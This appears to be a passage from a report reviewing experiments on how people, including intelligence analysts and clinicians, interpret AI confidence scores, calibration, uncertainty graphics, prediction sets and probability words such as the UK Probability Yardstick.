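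The later experiment, reported in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023), used a more noticeable display. In it, 201 online participants chose among six labels for each of 32 images of plants and animals, first unaided and then with the labels ranked by the classifier. For 102 of them, each label also had a percentage and a bar coloured from green to red according to its score.

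Before any advice, participants were right on 36% of the images and their average confidence was 43%. With ranked labels alone, accuracy was 52% and confidence 56%. When the labels also had percentages and bars, accuracy was 57% and confidence 58%. Only the accuracy difference between the two displays was significant. Advice from the model made people considerably more confident, but showing the scores added little to that confidence.

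People who saw the scores may have gained their five points through calibrated reliance, or by choosing the classifier's first-ranked label more often, even when it was wrong. That label was correct for 59% of the images, so a participant who always chose it would have outscored the average in both groups. Accuracy also varied less from person to person among those who saw the scores, as it would if they were converging on the same answers. The article doesn't report how often each group agreed with the classifier, which would help to decide between these explanations.

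Average confidence changed little when scores were shown, but the change differed with how much people said they knew. On the animal images, confidence rose among people who said they knew little about animals and fell among those who said they knew a lot. This left confidence about the same at every level of self-rated knowledge, whereas without scores it was higher among people who rated their knowledge highly. The plant images showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant at the researchers' 1% threshold, and nobody who saw scores had claimed to know plants well.

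This is mildly encouraging for experienced imagery analysts, since a score might moderate a specialist's excessive certainty. A novice might become surer without becoming more accurate, as the scores did not significantly improve accuracy on the animal images. However, these participants rated their own knowledge, and few are likely to have been real experts. The percentages also may not explain why accuracy improved in the second experiment but not in the first, because the task also changed from typing an answer to choosing one.

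One experiment suggests that the best format for a score may depend on which mistake the model makes. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) had 104 people, about half of them students, act as customer-service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. They matched ten emails to eight prepared replies, which an AI system had ranked. One group saw each reply's score as a decimal and the other saw it as a traffic light. No group worked without a score, so the experiment cannot show what displaying one adds.

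For two of the emails, the system ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second. In one case, the scores were 0.50 and 0.24, which some people saw as decimals and others saw as yellow and red traffic lights. Of the 53 people who saw decimals, 51 chose correctly, compared with 43 of the 51 who saw traffic lights. In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here, 35 of the 53 people who saw decimals chose correctly, compared with 45 of the 51 who saw traffic lights.

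The red light probably steered people away from the right answer in the first email, while two yellow lights left them to decide for themselves in the second. With decimals, one answer always had the highest score. But this explanation rests on only two emails, and a third produced a difference that Markus and colleagues could not explain. They reported accuracy and workload, but not agreement with the system or confidence in the answer. They also cite 2022 work by Rechkemmer and Yin, in which percentage scores had limited effects on reliance when people also saw the model's overall accuracy.

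### Clinicians reading ultrasound images

Clinicians resemble intelligence analysts more than online volunteers do, because they interpret ambiguous images for a living and their errors have consequences. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 American health professionals who work in breast-cancer care, about 60% of them radiologists. The participants classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant with help from a model that was 81% accurate overall.

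Everyone completed the same stages in the same order. They diagnosed ten images alone, then ten with the model's suggestion, then ten with a percentage for each diagnosis. In two further sets of ten, the display also marked where the tumour might be. The researchers classed a top score of 90% or more as high and anything below that as low, and compared both with the stage that had suggestions but no scores.

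Low scores reduced agreement with the model by 0.19 points and trust in it by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Clinicians also spent longer on images with low scores. High scores raised agreement and trust by about 0.1 points each, but these increases could easily be due to chance. The article's abstract says high scores "substantially increased trust", but its results do not support that. In the census experiment, by contrast, high scores had the larger effect.

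The effect on accuracy is unclear. The article reports a significant fall of 1.5 percentage points with high scores (p = 0.020) and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points with low scores (p = 0.675), where p is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the scores had no effect. Those figures imply that the high-score estimate is about 30 times more precise than the low-score one, yet for trust and agreement the two estimates are almost equally precise. Swapping either the two p-values or the two effects would make the accuracy estimates almost equally precise too, so there is probably a misprint. Depending on the misprint, the loss of accuracy could have occurred on the low-scored images, which were probably harder anyway, or on the high-scored ones, as Rezaeian and colleagues conclude, attributing it to overreliance.

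Even with corrected figures, the fixed order would make it hard to separate the effect of scores from the effects of practice or fatigue. The researchers also counted clinicians as giving the model's diagnosis whenever their agreement rating was above neutral, so the accuracy measure depends on the agreement measure. They asked clinicians how much they trusted the system, but not how sure they were of their own diagnoses.

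None of the five experiments that compared a score with no score reported its effect on all three outcomes:

| Experiment | Participants | Agreement with the model | Final accuracy | User's own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 72 online | Higher, mainly at high scores | No significant change | Not measured |
| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | 135 online | More switching with the weak and middle models, less with the best | Lower with the weak model, higher with the best | Effect not reported |
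| Subramanian | 286 online | Not reported | No significant change | No clear change |
| Subramanian and colleagues | 201 online | Not reported | Five points higher | No significant change on average |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | 28 clinicians | Lower at low scores | Unclear | Not measured |

The two experiments that measured users' confidence found no overall increase when a score was added, which counts against the worry that scores mainly make people more confident. But neither experiment reported how often users agreed with the model, so the results don't show whether users got better at telling right outputs from wrong ones or followed the model more often whether it was right or wrong.

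### Scores that are too high or too low

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues could not separate a model's calibration from its accuracy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) did so in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* by holding accuracy constant. They ran two experiments, each with 126 participants recruited through Prolific, who judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 70% of the time for every participant.

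The systems differed only in their scores, which averaged 60% for the underconfident system, 70% for the well-calibrated one and 80% for the overconfident one. Individual scores stayed within 15 points of the system's average. Each system was assigned 42 participants, who practiced on ten photographs, answered questions about the system, and then judged 30 more photographs without learning whether they were right.

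In the first experiment, participants had no feedback during practice either. Only 29% of people with the underconfident system and 26% of those with the overconfident system recognised it as such. Most thought the scores were about right. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but people accepted advice more often when the scores were inflated and less often when they were too low.

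In the second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants before the practice photographs whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also gave feedback on each practice answer and reported the system's overall accuracy at the end of practice. This time 76% recognised the underconfident system and 74% the overconfident one. The table shows how participants behaved on the 30 later photographs. The gain is measured from their first answers to their final ones.

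| Scores | Warning and feedback | Advice accepted | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Calibrated | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Too high | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Too low | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Calibrated | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| Too high | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

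The three percentages in each row cannot all be shares of the same decisions, so they are useful only for comparing groups.

Without warnings, inflated scores produced more overreliance than calibrated ones, and scores that were too low produced more underreliance. Both kinds of error cut the gain from working with the system by about five percentage points, but the gain was still positive in every group.

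The warning and feedback reduced overreliance on the overconfident system, as Li and colleagues had hoped, but increased underreliance by a similar amount. The gain in accuracy therefore rose only from 7.2 to 8.0 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants could have corrected the scores by subtracting ten points from each, which should have lowered their acceptance of advice from 70% to about 59%, the rate for the well-calibrated system. Acceptance instead fell to 46%.

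Trust also fell further than the warning justified. For the overconfident system, average trust in the scores dropped from 4.9 to 4.2, and trust in the predictions dropped from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were just as accurate. Trust also fell when people were warned that the system was underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its scores indicated. That warning should have led people to follow the system more, but their acceptance of its advice did not increase significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge the system as they would a coworker, taking overconfidence for arrogance and underconfidence for lack of skill.

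The wording of the warning may have contributed to the drop in trust. Its example of overconfidence was a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, which is twice the real gap. The experiment also combined the warning with feedback, so it cannot show which one reduced trust. And because Li and colleagues compared people across two separate experiments, differences between the groups could have affected the result.

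Neither experiment included a group without scores, so they do not show whether a misleading score is worse than none. The researchers also did not report how confident participants were in their own answers. Still, if tests show that an intelligence tool's outputs scored at 0.90 are right only 80% of the time, its designer will likely do better to display 0.80 than to display 0.90 with a warning that the model is overconfident.

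### When an overstated score can help

In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) improved people's answers by deliberately making scores less accurate. They gave online participants 32 questions with two possible answers on one of four subjects: the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in online comments, or a person's income. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants. It was roughly calibrated and right about 80% of the time, and participants knew this accuracy rate. Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale that recorded both their choice and their confidence. Their pay rose with confidence in correct answers and fell with confidence in wrong ones.

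In the initial data, with 49 to 79 people per subject, participants changed their response 35% to 56% of the time after receiving advice. Accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on paintings and from 70% to 74% on incomes. On every subject, accuracy stayed below the roughly 80% that participants would have achieved by always following the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these data to train a model of the participants. One part predicted whether a person would change a response at all, and the other predicted how far the pointer would move. They then searched for a way to alter the scores that would make the predicted final answers as accurate as possible. For an original score s of at least 0.5 for the recommended answer, the altered score was:

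displayed score = 1 / [1 + exp(−(αA + β))], where A = ln[s / (1 − s)]

The recommended answer never changes. A larger α makes the displayed score rise faster with the original score, and β sets a minimum. With α = 1 and β = 0, the displayed score equals the original. With α and β both set to 1, values chosen here for illustration, a score of 0.60 would appear as 0.80 and 0.90 as 0.96.

Overstating the confidence of the advice improved people's final answers in simulations and in tests with new participants, probably because people had been giving good advice too little weight. Suppose an analyst and a model disagree on 100 two-way questions, and the model is right on 65 of them. If the analyst accepts half the model's answers regardless of whether they are right, 50 final answers will be correct. If an inflated score leads the analyst to accept 70% instead, 56 will be correct.

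That improvement comes with more overreliance. Of the model's 35 wrong answers, the analyst would now accept 24 or 25 instead of 17 or 18. If an opponent's decoys left the model right on only 35 of the 100, the same increase in acceptance would reduce the analyst's correct answers from 50 to 44. The researchers' model of participants also predicted that people would be most likely to change their responses after confident advice that was wrong, partly because most of them had started with the right answer.

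This helps explain why Li and colleagues found the opposite. Their AI system was only about five points more accurate than people working alone, so people had less to gain from following it more often. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave advice that was 7 to 16 points more accurate than their participants, and fitted the altered scores to how those participants behaved. They also counted both accuracy and confidence in the final answer as performance, so some of the improvement they report is people becoming more confident.

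Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their method can mislead users and say it is unsuitable for practical use. In intelligence work, the altered number could also do harm after the analyst has made a decision. On the British scale, a true 90% chance that a vehicle is a launcher is "highly likely", but a displayed 96% would be "almost certain".

### Soldiers and combat identification

Defence researchers have studied a similar problem with combat-identification aids, which help soldiers tell friends from enemies. In one kind of system, a device on the rifle sends a query and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If no answer comes, the figure may be an enemy or a friend with a faulty transponder, so it helps to know how reliable the aid is. In simulations, researchers have told participants the aid's reliability and examined their response bias, which is their tendency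 to favour one answer regardless of the evidence.

Response bias comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's general readiness to say yes from the ability to tell two kinds of case apart. Applied to a model's outputs, H is the share of right outputs that a user accepts and F is the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard normal curve:

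ability to tell right from wrong: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose an analyst accepts 80% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones without a score, and 90% and 57% with one. In both cases d′ is about 1.1, so the analyst is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones with the score. Only the bias has changed, from about −0.3 to −0.7, where lower means more ready to accept. Yet if the model is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions to accept or reject rises from 76% to 81%.

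Users who know that an aid is unreliable still don't know which of its answers are wrong, so they need another way to check them. A soldier may have only seconds to decide and no chance to consult another source. An all-source analyst often has hours or days, and can ask for another image or look for an intercepted message. Information about reliability should therefore be more useful to the analyst. The military experiments, including later US Army-linked ones that show uncertainty in virtual reality, apply most directly to screening detections for immediate warning or targeting, and less to written assessments.

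## Reading confidence bands, shading, dot plots and calibration plots

Many tools draw uncertainty instead of printing a number. They may put a shaded band around a forecast, make a doubtful link in a network chart paler than the rest, or show the range of possible outcomes as a row of dots. A rule connects each drawing to a probability, and an analyst who doesn't know the rule has to guess it.

### Intervals for an average and for a single case

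A confidence band is a shaded range around an estimate, and an error bar is a similar range drawn as a line. Both began in scientific publications, according to the textbook chapter *Visualizing uncertainty*, but even there they have no single meaning. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of the error bars in one journal's 2012 articles. In 49% of cases the bar showed the standard error, which describes how precisely the researchers knew an average. In 42% it showed the standard deviation, which describes how much individual values vary. Another 5% had no explanation.

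The difference in width can be very large. Suppose a model has data from 400 exercises on how long a launcher crew takes to get ready to fire after leaving its garage. The average is 90 minutes and the standard deviation is 20 minutes. For an average m, a standard deviation s and n past cases, the two 95% intervals are approximately:

interval for the average: m ± 1.96 × s/√n

interval for a single case: m ± 1.96 × s × √(1 + 1/n)

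The interval for the average runs from 88 to 92 minutes, and the one for the next exercise from 51 to 129. More data would shrink the interval for the average towards zero but would hardly change the one for the next exercise, because crews' times would still vary. A minister who saw only the narrow band might conclude that the crew needs at least 88 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about 46% of crews would be ready sooner than that, and only 8% would finish inside the band.

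Hofman and colleagues tested this confusion on 2,351 online participants, in a study that did not involve AI. They asked people to imagine a contest in which two equally skilled players slide boulders across ice, and the longer slide wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Participants could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average, compared with 100 metres for the standard one. Slide distances had a standard deviation of 15.3 metres for both boulders, so the special boulder would win only 57% of the time. The researchers simulated 1,000 slides of each boulder and drew either the interval for the average (about ±0.95 metres) or the interval for a single slide (about ±30 metres).

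Participants who saw the interval for a single slide put their chance of winning with the special boulder at 67% on average, compared with 86% for those who saw the interval for the average. The second group also offered more for the boulder, 80 Ice Dollars against 50, although the expected gain was worth only 17.5. In the narrower display, which showed the interval for the average, the two bars were far apart, which probably made the special boulder look almost certain to win. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) tested eight designs online in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. They also warn that when a graphic emphasises averages, readers may overlook the uncertainty and treat the distance between two marks as the size of the effect.

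Explaining both intervals in the caption reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. With the fuller caption, participants who saw the narrow bars offered 72 Ice Dollars, and those who saw the wide bars offered 54.

A second experiment by Hofman and colleagues traced the error to people's estimates of how much individual slides vary. Participants placed 100 balls on a scale to show where they expected 100 slides to end. They located the averages well whichever graphic they had seen. But people who had seen intervals for the average expected slides to vary with a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well under the true 15.3. People who had seen intervals for a single slide expected about 17.5 metres, as did people who had watched an animation of individual slides. Drawing the intervals for the average on the same long axis as the wider single-slide intervals reduced the error only somewhat.

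These participants were lay people, and analysts with statistical training might do better. However, in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues found that medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty also overestimated effects when a graphic showed only how precisely the average was known. Their perceptions were more accurate when the graphic also showed how much individual outcomes varied.

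Readers can misunderstand even an interval of the right kind. *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues) describes research on weather forecasts in which people mistook the uncertainty range around a predicted temperature for the day's high and low. Other readers assume every value inside an error bar is equally likely. If the times in the launcher example follow a bell curve, a time near 90 minutes is about seven times as likely as one near 51 or 129.

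Intelligence customers usually ask about one unit on one night, so they need the interval for a single case. The interval for the average is useful for questions such as whether crews have become faster since last year. If a tool labels its band only "95% confidence", the analyst has to find out which interval it shows.

### Darkness and thickness in a network chart

Shading and line thickness are less explicit than a band because they have no axis to read a value from. They are common in the network charts that analysts use to show who is connected to whom. In *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025) compared shading and line thickness with probability words, using 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets who volunteered while attending training.

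Each participant received three paper charts. On each chart, 12 links joined a central point to 12 people identified only by letters, and the participant judged how likely each person was to belong to an insurgent group, from 0 to 100%. One chart labelled the links with the seven terms of the UK's Probability Yardstick and the American "roughly even chance". In another, the links ranged from white to black, and in the third from thin to thick. Each chart had eight levels, four of which appeared twice under different letters. The instructions attributed the charts to three human analysts, so the experiment did not test reactions to AI. The charts had no legend, and nobody told participants whether darker or thicker meant more likely.

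| Measure | Words | Darkness | Thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who read the scale in the expected direction | 98% | 81% | 93% |
| Average sensitivity (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Average gap between the highest and lowest reader | 64 points | 56 points | 53 points |
| Same answer when a level appeared again | 84% | 63% | 54% |

Participants answered in the expected direction if they read "likely" as more probable than "unlikely", and a darker or thicker link as more probable than a paler or thinner one. Sensitivity is the slope of a line fitted to a participant's answers. A sensitivity of 0.80 means that the answer rises by eight points when the intended probability rises by ten. The intended probability of a word was the middle of its official range, while for the links, Dhami and colleagues spaced the eight levels almost evenly from 0 to 100%.

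Words did significantly better than thickness, but darkness did not differ significantly from either. The researchers ignored the direction of the slope for darkness and thickness because either direction was a legitimate reading without a legend. Someone who thought the blackest link was the least probable could therefore still get a perfect score, so the comparison overstates how well people read the lines. If the people who reversed the scale were as sensitive as everyone else, counting their slopes as negative would reduce the average to about 0.48 for darkness and 0.62 for thickness. On an unlabelled chart, about 12 of these 62 readers would have mistaken the strongest suspects for the weakest. A legend would probably prevent most of those errors.

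A legend might do less to reduce the spread between readers. The gaps of 53 to 64 points did not differ significantly between formats. Each gap is between the two most extreme readers at that level, so a single unusual reader could widen it considerably. Even so, two colleagues could look at the same link and report very different odds.

The repeat results may favour words because all 12 links were on the page together, and it is easier to notice that "likely" appears twice than to see that two lines are the same grey. Answers were significantly more consistent for words than for thickness, but not than for darkness. The average difference between the two answers, counting unchanged answers as zero, was three points for words, four for darkness and five for thickness. People changed their reading of a word less often than their reading of a line, but the answers that did change therefore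 moved by more, roughly 19 points for words and 11 for either kind of line.

Participants also read thickness less consistently than darkness. They often gave two neighbouring thicknesses the same probability and then jumped at the next one. The inconsistency scores were 0.121 for thickness and 0.104 for darkness, a difference of about 16%. Dhami and colleagues report that people were 54% more inconsistent with thickness, but that figure is thickness's share of the two scores combined. They suggest that darkness is easier because it has natural end points in black and white, whereas a line can always be thicker.

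### What the Dutch participants took the words to mean

The word chart shows how these readers understood the official vocabulary without a table of definitions to consult. All the terms were in English, which was not the language of the country where they trained.

| Term | Median reading | Middle of the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 30% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% | 15% |
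| Unlikely | 30% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 45% |
| Roughly even chance (US) | 50% | 50% |
| Likely | 70% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 85% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 97.5% |

Most of the error came from two terms. The median estimate for "remote chance", the lowest term on the British scale, was 30%, the same as for "unlikely" and three times the estimate for "highly unlikely". Individual estimates for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. The median estimate for "realistic possibility", which means just under an even chance, was 60%.

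The four terms that appeared twice were "highly unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "highly likely". Their average sensitivity was 1.03, compared with 0.81 for darkness and 0.83 for thickness at the matching levels. Words therefore worked very well away from the ends and the middle of the scale. The British list would probably have scored much better overall with different terms for its lowest and middle ranges.

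Language may explain part of the problem, but Ho and colleagues had already found that British and Canadian analysts assigned too high a probability to "remote chance". Dhami and colleagues recommend that PHIA drop "realistic possibility". They note that none of the British analysts in an earlier study by Dhami used the term unprompted, and that people interpret "possible" very broadly.

They also propose printing the probability words in assessments in different thicknesses or shades. Their results give little reason to expect this to help, because neither visual format beat words on sensitivity or consistency, and the experiment did not test words combined with either format. They cite an earlier study in which adding visual cues to words was not particularly helpful.

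### Icon arrays and faint maps

The Dutch participants estimated probabilities but did not have to act on them. A graphic may also affect what people do even when they know the probability. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, tested this with a wildfire game that did not involve a model. The laboratory ran related experiments to identify pitfalls in presenting algorithms' outputs to decision-makers, according to *The Impact of Specificity on Human Interpretations of State Uncertainty* (2022).

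Matzen and colleagues recruited 50 people online for one experiment and 48 for another. In each trial, a participant learned the chance that a fire would reach their cabin and decided whether to stay or leave. The chance appeared either as numbers, such as "a 60 in 100 chance", or as an icon array, a grid of 100 squares or houses with 60 in a different colour. A correct decision earned five cents. Leaving always cost two cents, and staying in a cabin that burned cost ten cents.

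With a probability p that the cabin burns, the expected earnings in cents are:

leaving: 5p − 2

staying: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Staying and leaving have equal expected earnings when the risk is 35%, so a participant trying to earn the most should leave whenever the risk is higher, however it is displayed. But people left more often when icons showed the risk than when the same risk appeared as a number. Using pictures of houses instead of squares, or scattering the coloured icons instead of grouping them, could strengthen the effect. Only four of the 98 participants made consistent decisions across all the formats.

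An icon array states the probability exactly, so its readers did not have to estimate it from a shade of grey. The array seems to have changed how serious a 40% risk felt. Extra departures pay off when the risk is above 35% and waste money when it is below, so whether this effect helps depends on how readily people would leave without the array.

Pictures do not always make people more cautious. Matzen and colleagues describe an earlier wildfire experiment by Cheong and colleagues in which people left, and decided correctly, more often with numerical probabilities than with maps. Under time pressure, though, people did significantly worse with numbers than with maps. The maps required people to estimate the risk at their house, which may account for the different result.

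Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Risks*, found that participants evacuated less often when a map showed risk through transparency, with the colour fading as the risk fell, than when it used other formats. This held for every colour tested. Adding a conspicuous border to the risk areas only partly corrected the effect. On a map of possible launcher sites, a pale patch with a 40% probability might get less attention than a printed "40%".

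Fading is also ambiguous in intelligence work. A pale marker could mean that a launcher is probably not there, or that one probably is there but the evidence is weak. Analysts distinguish these as probability and analytic confidence, and a single shade cannot show both. *Visualizing Uncertainty to Promote Clinicians’ Understanding of Measurement Error* describes a study in which most teachers found blur and colour value confusing as signs of uncertainty in test scores. The graphics either had no effect on the teachers' decisions or made them interpret the scores less well.

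### Dot plots and a model's predictions

A quantile dot plot shows a probability distribution as dots that a reader can count. With 20 dots, each one stands for a 5% chance. If the dots show how long the launcher crew may take to get ready, and three of them fall before 70 minutes, the chance that the crew is ready by then is about 15%. Hofman and colleagues cite an experiment in which such plots improved people's decisions about public transport. Readers may mistake the dots for observations, but the designer chooses how many to draw. A model based on four exercises and one based on four thousand can both be shown with 20 dots.

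In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments on graphics showing a real model's uncertainty. The network charts and wildfire games did not use AI predictions. Marusich works at the US Army Research Laboratory, but the participants were online volunteers doing civilian tasks. They judged whether a person had a high income, was a good credit risk or would pass a course. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

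In the first experiment, 445 people each made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether they were right. One group had no help, another saw the model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a graphic showing a single estimate of how certain it was.

The prediction alone raised accuracy considerably. Adding the uncertainty graphic raised it further, but only by about a quarter as much, judging from the test statistics, and this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The graphic also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, so they were more likely to be right when they felt sure. Decision times did not differ significantly, so the gain did not come from people taking longer.

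Marusich and colleagues did not report how often people accepted correct predictions and how often they accepted wrong ones. Some or all of the gain in accuracy could therefore have come from following the model more often. The model was right on 76% to 88% of the cases, depending on the task. Only two of the 150 people who saw predictions alone did better than the model, as did seven of the 148 who also saw the graphic. People had no information that the model lacked, which made it hard to beat.

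The second experiment tested four graphics on 600 new participants. Half saw a single probability and half saw a spread of probabilities. Within each half, some saw a needle on a scale and others saw a dot plot. Neither choice made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.60 for the spread and p = 0.69 for the type of graphic), and neither improved the match between confidence and accuracy. Each comparison had 300 people per group, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect. But every participant saw some form of uncertainty, so it could not repeat the comparison with people who saw only a prediction.

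The task may explain why the spread did not help. When someone must choose between two answers and both errors are equally bad, the best choice depends only on which answer is more probable. It is best to accept a prediction at 0.80 whether the spread around it is narrow or wide. Unlike the experiment's participants, an analyst can also wait for another image, and a wide spread could be a good reason to do so.

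The spread showed how much the model's probability changed when its input changed slightly. The researchers made 100 copies of each case with small random changes, ran the model on all of them, and took the range that held 95% of the resulting probabilities. An image tool that used this method might show a launcher score of 0.90 with a band from 0.87 to 0.93. That band would mean that small changes to the image barely move the score, not that 87% to 93% of such labels are correct. The band could be just as narrow if the model had mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher.

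Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to check their estimates before showing them to anyone, and say that without those answers the method would be "reckless and naive". Their check used the Brier score, which for a case with true outcome y (1 or 0) and n copies with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is:

Brier score = [(y − p₁)² + (y − p₂)² + … + (y − pₙ)²] / n

They found that scores below about 0.25 corresponded almost perfectly to correct predictions. With two possible labels, this is largely arithmetic, because a model that picks the right label has given it a probability above 0.5, which puts the squared difference below 0.25. The pattern therefore shows that the altered copies got much the same probabilities as the original case, but not that predictions at 0.80 were right 80% of the time, which an analyst would need to know.

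### Prediction sets

A tool can also show uncertainty by giving more than one possible label. A prediction set is a list of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The list gets longer as images get harder for the model to classify.

In the simplest version of conformal prediction, the usual method, developers take n labelled images that the model did not train on. For each image, they calculate 1 minus the score the model gave the true label, so a large value means the model did badly. They sort these values from smallest to largest. For a 90% target, they round 0.9 × (n + 1) up to a whole number and call the value at that position q. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label with a score of at least 1 − q.

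If there are 999 such images and the 900th value is 0.94, the tool lists every label that scores at least 0.06. The vehicle with scores of 0.90 for missile launcher, 0.07 for fuel truck and 0.03 for crane gets the set "missile launcher, fuel truck".

The method guarantees that sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average, over images drawn from the same source as the 999. The analyst can't conclude from this that there is a 90% chance that this vehicle is one of the two. If three-quarters of the images are clear and their sets are right 97% of the time, the sets for the cloudy quarter could be right only 69% of the time and the average would still be 90%.

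Rare targets make the average more misleading. If one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, a tool could leave "missile launcher" out of the set for every real launcher and still reach 90% overall, because the other 99 vehicles would keep the average high enough. Developers can avoid this by calculating a separate q from launcher images alone, if they have enough of them. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new images differ from the old ones, as they would with a new sensor or an opponent's decoys.

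Readers can mistake a set with one label for a certainty and a set with two labels for an even choice, even when the two scores are 0.90 and 0.07. They can also assume that a label outside the set is impossible.

Subramanian's experiments with ranked labels are only a rough guide to how people would use prediction sets, because the lists were always the same length. A prediction set gets longer when the model is less certain, but an analyst who thinks of the tool as "usually giving two or three options" may stop noticing the length.

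### Using a calibration plot on a single case

A calibration plot shows how often a model's past outputs were correct at different confidence scores. Unlike the other graphics, it contains no information about the image on the analyst's screen, so the analyst has to estimate the probability for that one case from the model's record on many past cases.

The overconfident image tool's 200 highest-scoring detections had an average score of 0.95, and 160 of them were real launchers. To interpret a new detection scored 0.95, an analyst finds that score on the horizontal axis of the calibration plot and reads the height of the point above it, which is 0.80. A common mistake would be to read the diagonal line instead, which only repeats the score. An analyst can also easily misread a point below the diagonal as a sign that the model's scores were too low, when it means they were too high.

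The analyst then needs to know how many outputs the point is based on. If accuracy is 80% across 200 outputs, the margin of error is about five or six percentage points either way. With only ten outputs, the same accuracy could easily be luck, but many plots draw the two points the same size.

Next, the analyst has to ask whether the new image is similar to the old ones. Suppose 150 of the 200 detections came from clear images, of which 138 were correct, and 50 came from partly cloudy images, of which 22 were correct. The plot shows only the combined accuracy of 80%, but accuracy was 92% for clear images and 44% for partly cloudy ones. An analyst who sees cloud in the new image should use the 44% figure.

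The base rate can change the probability again. If half the vehicles in the test were launchers, but only one in ten is a launcher where the analyst is looking, correcting for the base rate lowers the 80% to about 31%. A detection that the tool scored at 0.95 is then "unlikely" to be a launcher on the British scale.

None of the experiments on bands, network charts, wildfires or AI predictions described above gave participants a calibration plot. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, whose participants overcorrected when told in words that a system was overconfident. Someone using a calibration plot has to make a similar correction, but must first read it off the graph.

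The tool would be safer if it printed the past results for similar scores next to the detection, such as "of 200 past detections with scores like this, 160 were launchers", along with the sensor, the region and the share of launchers in the test. The analyst would still have to judge whether the new case resembles the old ones, but would have the facts to do so.

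## Turning a model's score into words such as "likely"

Suppose the analyst is satisfied, after testing and a base-rate correction, that the vehicle has a 90% chance of being a missile launcher. The minister still needs to know whether the unit is preparing to fire. The analyst has to estimate that separate probability, choose a term for it from the official scale, and hope the minister reads the term as the scale defines it. Information can be lost at each step. The experiments on these steps did not involve AI, but several tested serving analysts or officials.

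### From the vehicle to the unit's intentions

The earlier estimate of a 27% chance that the unit is preparing to fire assumed that no other vehicle could fire. Suppose instead that the unit may have a real launcher hidden in a garage, which leaves a 5% chance of preparations even if this vehicle is not a launcher. If it is a launcher, the chance is still 30%. Write s for the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, a for the chance of preparations if it is, and b for the chance if it is not:

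P(preparing to fire) = s × a + (1 − s) × b

With these figures, the probability is 0.90 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 27.5%, which is still "unlikely" on the UK's Probability Yardstick.

A better classifier would barely change the judgement. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the result from 27.5% to 29.8%, and even complete certainty about the vehicle would lift it only to 30%. If s stayed at 0.90 but an intercepted message raised a from 30% to 50%, the result would be 45.5%, a "realistic possibility". An analyst with a few spare hours should probably spend them on the unit's behaviour, even though the score is the more conspicuous number.

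The formula assumes that the image affects the chance of firing only by showing what the vehicle is. If the image also shows a raised launch tube, the analyst should increase *a*.

The sentence "It is highly likely that a launcher has deployed in preparation for firing" combines two claims that have different probabilities, and a reader would reasonably apply "highly likely" to both. An analyst could avoid this by writing two sentences, one stating that the vehicle is highly likely to be a launcher and the other that the unit is unlikely to be preparing to fire.

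### Probabilities that the scales blur

The gaps between the British ranges add up to roughly 30% of the scale. The table shows how each country would word some example probabilities.

| Probability | UK term | US term |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | None (between "remote chance" and "highly unlikely") | Very unlikely |
| 27.5% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 38% | None (between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility") | Unlikely |
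| 47% | Realistic possibility | Roughly even chance |
| 50% | None (between "realistic possibility" and "likely") | Roughly even chance |
| 77% | None (between "likely" and "highly likely") | Likely |
| 80% | Highly likely | Likely or very likely |
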